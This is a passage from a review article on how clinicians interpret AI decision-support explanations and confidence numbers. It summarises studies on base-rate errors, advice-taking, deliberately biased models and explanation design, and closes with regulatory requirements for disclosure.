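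When a trial isn't possible, researchers can compare past patients who received different care. Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*, studied patients at seven emergency departments in Utah. They counted hospital admissions within seven days and deaths within 30 days among patients whom doctors had first sent home. The Pittsburgh data had no patients who were first sent home. But the Utah doctors presumably sent home the people who seemed least ill, so the results may not apply to the patients they admitted.

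Statistical methods can partly correct for such choices. Luo and Sward propose one of them, propensity score matching, for deciding when a patient can safely leave an asthma care program. A low predicted risk doesn't settle this, because the program may be what keeps the risk low. The method has three steps:

1. Build a model that predicts each patient's chance of being enrolled in the program, called the propensity score.
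2. Match each enrolled patient with someone who has a similar score but is not enrolled.
3. Compare the average outcomes of the two groups and treat the difference as the program's effect.

The result depends on assumptions that researchers should state. Both kinds of care must have been given to comparable patients, which rules out the Pittsburgh data because nobody there was treated at home. The record must also contain everything important that influenced both enrollment and the outcome. This is doubtful for asthma programs, since Luo and Sward say that care managers consider social factors when they decide whom to enroll. If the managers tend to choose homeless patients and the data don't record homelessness, the matched patients outside the program will mostly have homes. The program could then look useless, or even harmful, even though it was helping.

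## What clinicians do when shown explanations and numbers

A clinician who sees a rule with "confidence 51.7%" has to work out what the percentage describes and how much it should change her own estimate. Doctors found this hard with ordinary laboratory tests long before programs gave explanations. More recent experiments test what clinicians do with a program's advice, but most vary the explanation, not the number.

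### Estimating the chance of disease after a test

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 20 senior doctors, 20 junior doctors and 20 medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely it is that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. In their example, the disease affects one person in 1,000, the test has a false positive rate of 5%, and the doctor knows nothing else about the person.

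The most common answer, from 27 of the 60, was 95%. Only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2%. The calculation is short if it uses counts of people and assumes that the test finds everyone with the disease:

1. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive.
2. Of the other 999, 5% also test positive, which is about 50 people.
3. So one of the 51 people with a positive result has the disease, or 2%.

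Those who answered 95% had probably subtracted 5% from 100%. That gives the specificity, which is the percentage of people without the disease who test negative, but the question was about people who test positive. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the question with 61 doctors and students in Boston (*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, 2014). Fourteen got it right, and the most common answer was again 95%.

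The three steps above use natural frequencies, which are counts from a single population, such as "9 of 100 such patients". In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors four problems each, two in percentages and two in natural frequencies. One problem was to estimate the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. The doctors solved 10% of the problems in percentages and 46% of those in natural frequencies, which is still less than half. The counts help because they already include the base rate, whereas a reader of percentages has to remember to multiply by it.

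This evidence applies only partly to rules. The doctors in the experiment had to calculate a positive predictive value, but a rule's confidence already is one, so the experiment doesn't show that clinicians would understand "12 of 19" better than "63%". Counts do make it easier to say which group a number describes. It is hard to mistake "45 of the 87 past records that met these conditions" for "45 of the 1,184 records with a hospital encounter". The wording "96 of 100 altered records got the same prediction" is clumsy, but few doctors would mistake it for a patient's risk.

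### A percentage beside a list of facts

*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) tested a percentage and a readable explanation together. Seven clinicians with no special knowledge of balance disorders considered up to eight imaginary patients with problems such as vertigo and falls. They typed each patient's findings into a program, which returned a diagnosis, its certainty as a percentage, and a list of facts behind the diagnosis.

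The researchers had made up the eight diagnoses and their percentages in advance. Four had a certainty below 30% and four had a certainty above 75%, and two in each group were wrong. The clinicians knew only that the program had a database and could make mistakes.

The clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 diagnoses shown with a high certainty percentage and 18 of the 26 shown with a low one. Two clinicians account for the gap, since each accepted three of four high-certainty diagnoses but only one of four low-certainty ones. One clinician accepted low-certainty diagnoses slightly more often. The other four accepted both kinds equally often, and three of them accepted every diagnosis they saw.

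Bussone and colleagues conclude that the percentage had only a slight effect, but their study was too small to establish this. An experiment would need about 220 independent decisions at each level of certainty to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Ignoring the percentage did no harm in this study, because diagnoses shown with percentages above 75% were right no more often than those below 30%.

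The length of the list seemed to matter more. Four clinicians saw the patient's history, symptoms and examination results, and three saw only the examination results.

| Decision | Full list | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Rejected a right diagnosis | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Made the right decision overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Clinicians with the full list accepted more diagnoses, both correct and incorrect, so their overall accuracy was no better. One accepted a diagnosis saying, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Clinicians with the short list thought the program had ignored the patient's history, which made them doubt it even when it was right. The samples are again tiny, so individual clinicians' tendency to agree with programs could easily have affected the results more than the list did.

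In the interviews, four clinicians made comments that showed they did not understand the percentage. One asked whether a certainty of 19% for Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct. Another wondered why the certainty was so low if the program had given only one diagnosis. These clinicians struggled with what the number meant, not with arithmetic, so natural frequencies alone would not have helped them.

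Bussone and colleagues recommend that programs explain what the figure means, show it for every possible diagnosis, and show how it follows from the evidence. Their participants also wanted to see the findings that counted against a diagnosis. The Washington asthma display omits these too.

### Explanations and the weight of advice

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, measured how much an explanation changes a clinician's estimate. Their 28 participants were 20 nurses, five doctors and three other health workers. Each read a patient's history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the program's prediction and gave a second estimate. They did this for two patients, seeing the prediction alone for one and the prediction with an explanation for the other. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses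 behind the prediction and summarized them in writing.

The measure was:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |program's advice − first estimate|

The program gave only a yes or a no, and the researchers counted "yes" as 100%. A nurse who started at 40% and moved to 70% would have a weight of 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

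Participants moved further toward the program's answer when they had an explanation. The median weight they gave the answer was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). But they did not become more confident in their estimates, and most found the explanation unsatisfactory.

It is hard to call this good or bad, because the study used only patients for whom the program was right. If the program had been wrong, the same willingness to move toward its answer would have made the doctors' estimates worse. Counting "yes" as 100% also makes the weights hard to interpret. A doctor might trust the program entirely and still think that a patient it flags has only a 70% chance of a heart attack. One doctor in the study asked for a number showing how likely the heart attack was.

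Other studies have relied more on clinicians' opinions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when its output came with a text explanation and marked regions of the image. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians rated a program as more useful when it showed the features behind its advice.

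The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports positive effects on trust in 24 of 33 studies and on decision-making in 23 of 34. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a positive effect and two a negative one. Higher trust helps patients only if clinicians can still tell when the program is wrong.

### When the program is wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A model rated the likelihood of each disease. Half of the clinicians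 also got a heatmap, a colored overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced its ratings.

Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased. One of these gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted the bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover.

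More clinicians might object to the model's use of a patient's age if they saw it stated in a written rule, such as "age 80 or over, therefore pneumonia", instead of seeing a heatmap over the ribs. The trial used only images, so it can't show whether they would.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found that written explanations have problems of their own. In its first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten of the 12. Each participant saw one of four displays. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a language model now several generations old. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points.

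| Display | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result only because the model was usually right. Compared with the plain prediction in the first row, it scored 4.8 points higher when the model was right and 6.5 points lower when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the plain prediction would work better for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

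The errors were easy to believe. In one case, the model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented findings but often relied on features that were unclear or only partly present. A reader who checked whether each feature was visible could therefore have confirmed most of the explanation and still reached the wrong diagnosis.

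### Why doctors were harder to mislead

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. This was much harder than choosing between two answers, and without help their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The model's suggestions raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The physicians improved most when they saw the plain prediction with the model's confidence, unlike the public, who improved most with the written explanation.

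*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the model was wrong. This is encouraging, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the public started at about 70%. Better evidence that experience protects doctors comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and followed wrong advice more often than the physicians did. Xu attributes this to experts being able to check the text against what they already know, while beginners treat the text itself as part of the evidence.

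Participants also deferred more to the model when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI notes that this effect was especially strong among physicians who got the written explanation first. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the model's can compare the two.

### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Averages can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each judged 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had found similar, indicating, for example, that the fetus looked like one at 30 weeks.

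| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

The model's estimate clearly helped clinicians. The further improvement of 1.4 days when they also saw the explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.6). That test assumes different people took part in each stage, but comparing each clinician's own results across the two stages gives a similar result (p about 0.35). Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

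Six of the ten participants improved with the explanation, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. That person's average error rose by 4.4 days.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimate every time. In the last stage, they sometimes ignored the model when it was more accurate than they were, and sometimes followed it when it was less accurate. The first mistake was more common, so too little reliance was the larger problem, unlike in the JAMA trial, where clinicians relied too much on the biased models. Estimating age by eye was an unfamiliar task, since sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart.

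Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with a study by Nagendran and colleagues, in which doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much it influenced their prescriptions. They also cite work on antidepressants in which explanations of wrong recommendations made treatment choices worse. A hospital can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out which of these effects explanations are having.

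### What readers add to an explanation

People can also understand an explanation correctly and still conclude more than it supports. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left open as true, false or impossible to infer.

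One explanation was a sentence like "If your glucose had been 150 and your BMI 30, the model would have predicted a low risk." It gives one change that would alter the prediction. It doesn't show that glucose and BMI are the most important factors, although that is a natural conclusion.

| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Plot of how two measurements change the prediction | 85% |
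| Bar chart of each measurement's importance | 68% |
| Sentence about a change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanation left open. Their best result was 39%, for the sentence about a change, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. The plot and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, but participants were significantly worse at recognizing the limits of these two than the limits of the sentence. People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than people who realized they couldn't draw one.

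Readers may make similar mistakes with a short if-then rule, such as taking its conditions for causes, because it is so easy to read. The participants were not clinicians, so the size of the problem may differ in a hospital. But one study in the 2026 review of medical imaging tested clinicians on six kinds of output and found that how well they understood the output often differed from how well they thought they did. Asking doctors what a rule means is therefore a better test of their understanding than asking whether they understand the rule.

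### Which experiments varied a number

Only Bussone and colleagues changed a number while keeping a readable explanation beside it.

| Study | Explanation | Number on the screen | Varied separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussone and colleagues | List of the patient's findings | Certainty, below 30% or above 75% | Yes |
| Panigutti and colleagues | Highlighted diagnoses and a written summary | No probability | No |
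| University of Michigan | Heatmap | Rating for each disease | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Heatmap, similar photographs or text | Model's confidence, in the plain display | No |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Similar images and heatmaps | Estimated age, as a range of about two weeks | No |
| Xuan and colleagues | Plot, bar chart, sentence or the model itself | Importance scores or model weights | No |

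None of the six studies tested support, rule confidence, anchor precision or rule coverage. The certainty used in the first row's study was invented, so the result can't show how clinicians would treat a percentage that had proved reliable on earlier patients.

Many developers do not test their explanations on clinicians. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, another review from 2026, covers 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in clinics. Only two showed clinical users any explanation, and one of those displayed confidence scores with boxes around suspicious areas. None of the 20 examined whether users understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

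### Should the number be on the screen?

Hiding the number would remove a reason to doubt the explanation, which can be persuasive by itself. Without counts, a rule that held for 45 of 87 past records looks as strong as one that held for 34 of 37. The best argument for hiding the number is that clinicians may not know what it means, as four of the seven in the balance study did not. Hiding it would stop a doctor from mistaking a complete record for a high risk.

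A number could also plausibly make a weak claim look scientific, and the gap between 21 and 18 accepted diagnoses is far too little evidence to rule this out. Printing the counts should reduce the risk, but none of these experiments tested that. A developer who prints them should therefore check that clinicians treat "12 of 19" differently from "63.2%".

Bussone and colleagues also mention showing the model's sensitivity and specificity so that clinicians can judge how reliable it is. But a clinician may then make the same mistake as the Harvard doctors in 1978 and read "specificity 95%" to mean that a flagged patient has a 95% chance of the disease. It would be safer to print how many of the flagged patients at her own hospital turned out to have it.

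Extra information takes time to read. One doctor in the heart attack study complained that the explanation made her decision "a lengthy and arduous process". The ultrasound clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per image without the explanation and 19.6 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A line with two counts would take much less time to read than the image comparisons those clinicians studied.

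A score should not appear beside a diagnosis as "confidence" unless someone has compared it with what happened to patients. A list of the missing findings, like the one in CKG Reasoner, could replace an evidence completeness of 80%. A model's consistency across altered records is useful to the people who check the software, but clinicians rarely need it while seeing a patient.

When to show the prediction, explanation and number is a separate choice. The dermatology results support asking for the clinician's own estimate first. This would suit a doctor making a diagnosis but would be impractical for a care manager, whose list of 1,464 flagged patients exists so that she doesn't have to assess everyone first.

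*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes trials that compare a prediction shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and its uncertainty. Trials of rules should add a fourth group that gets the prediction and the number without the explanation, to show what the number does by itself. Each group should also see some wrong predictions. Otherwise, a display that only makes people agree more with the predictions would look like a success, as in the heart attack study.

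### What the rules on disclosure require

In the United States, some decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The University of Michigan reports that, at the time of the JAMA trial, Food and Drug Administration guidance called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible for this purpose. The trial is evidence that such a review may not catch a biased model. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, the European Union's AI Act will require developers to state their systems' accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. It will also require that the people overseeing such a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Read literally, the duty to make output interpretable also covers a percentage beside a rule. Nicolson and colleagues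 object that the Act assumes explanations will improve oversight, when explanations made some participants in their study less accurate. They want regulators to consider tests of how explanations affect the people who use them.
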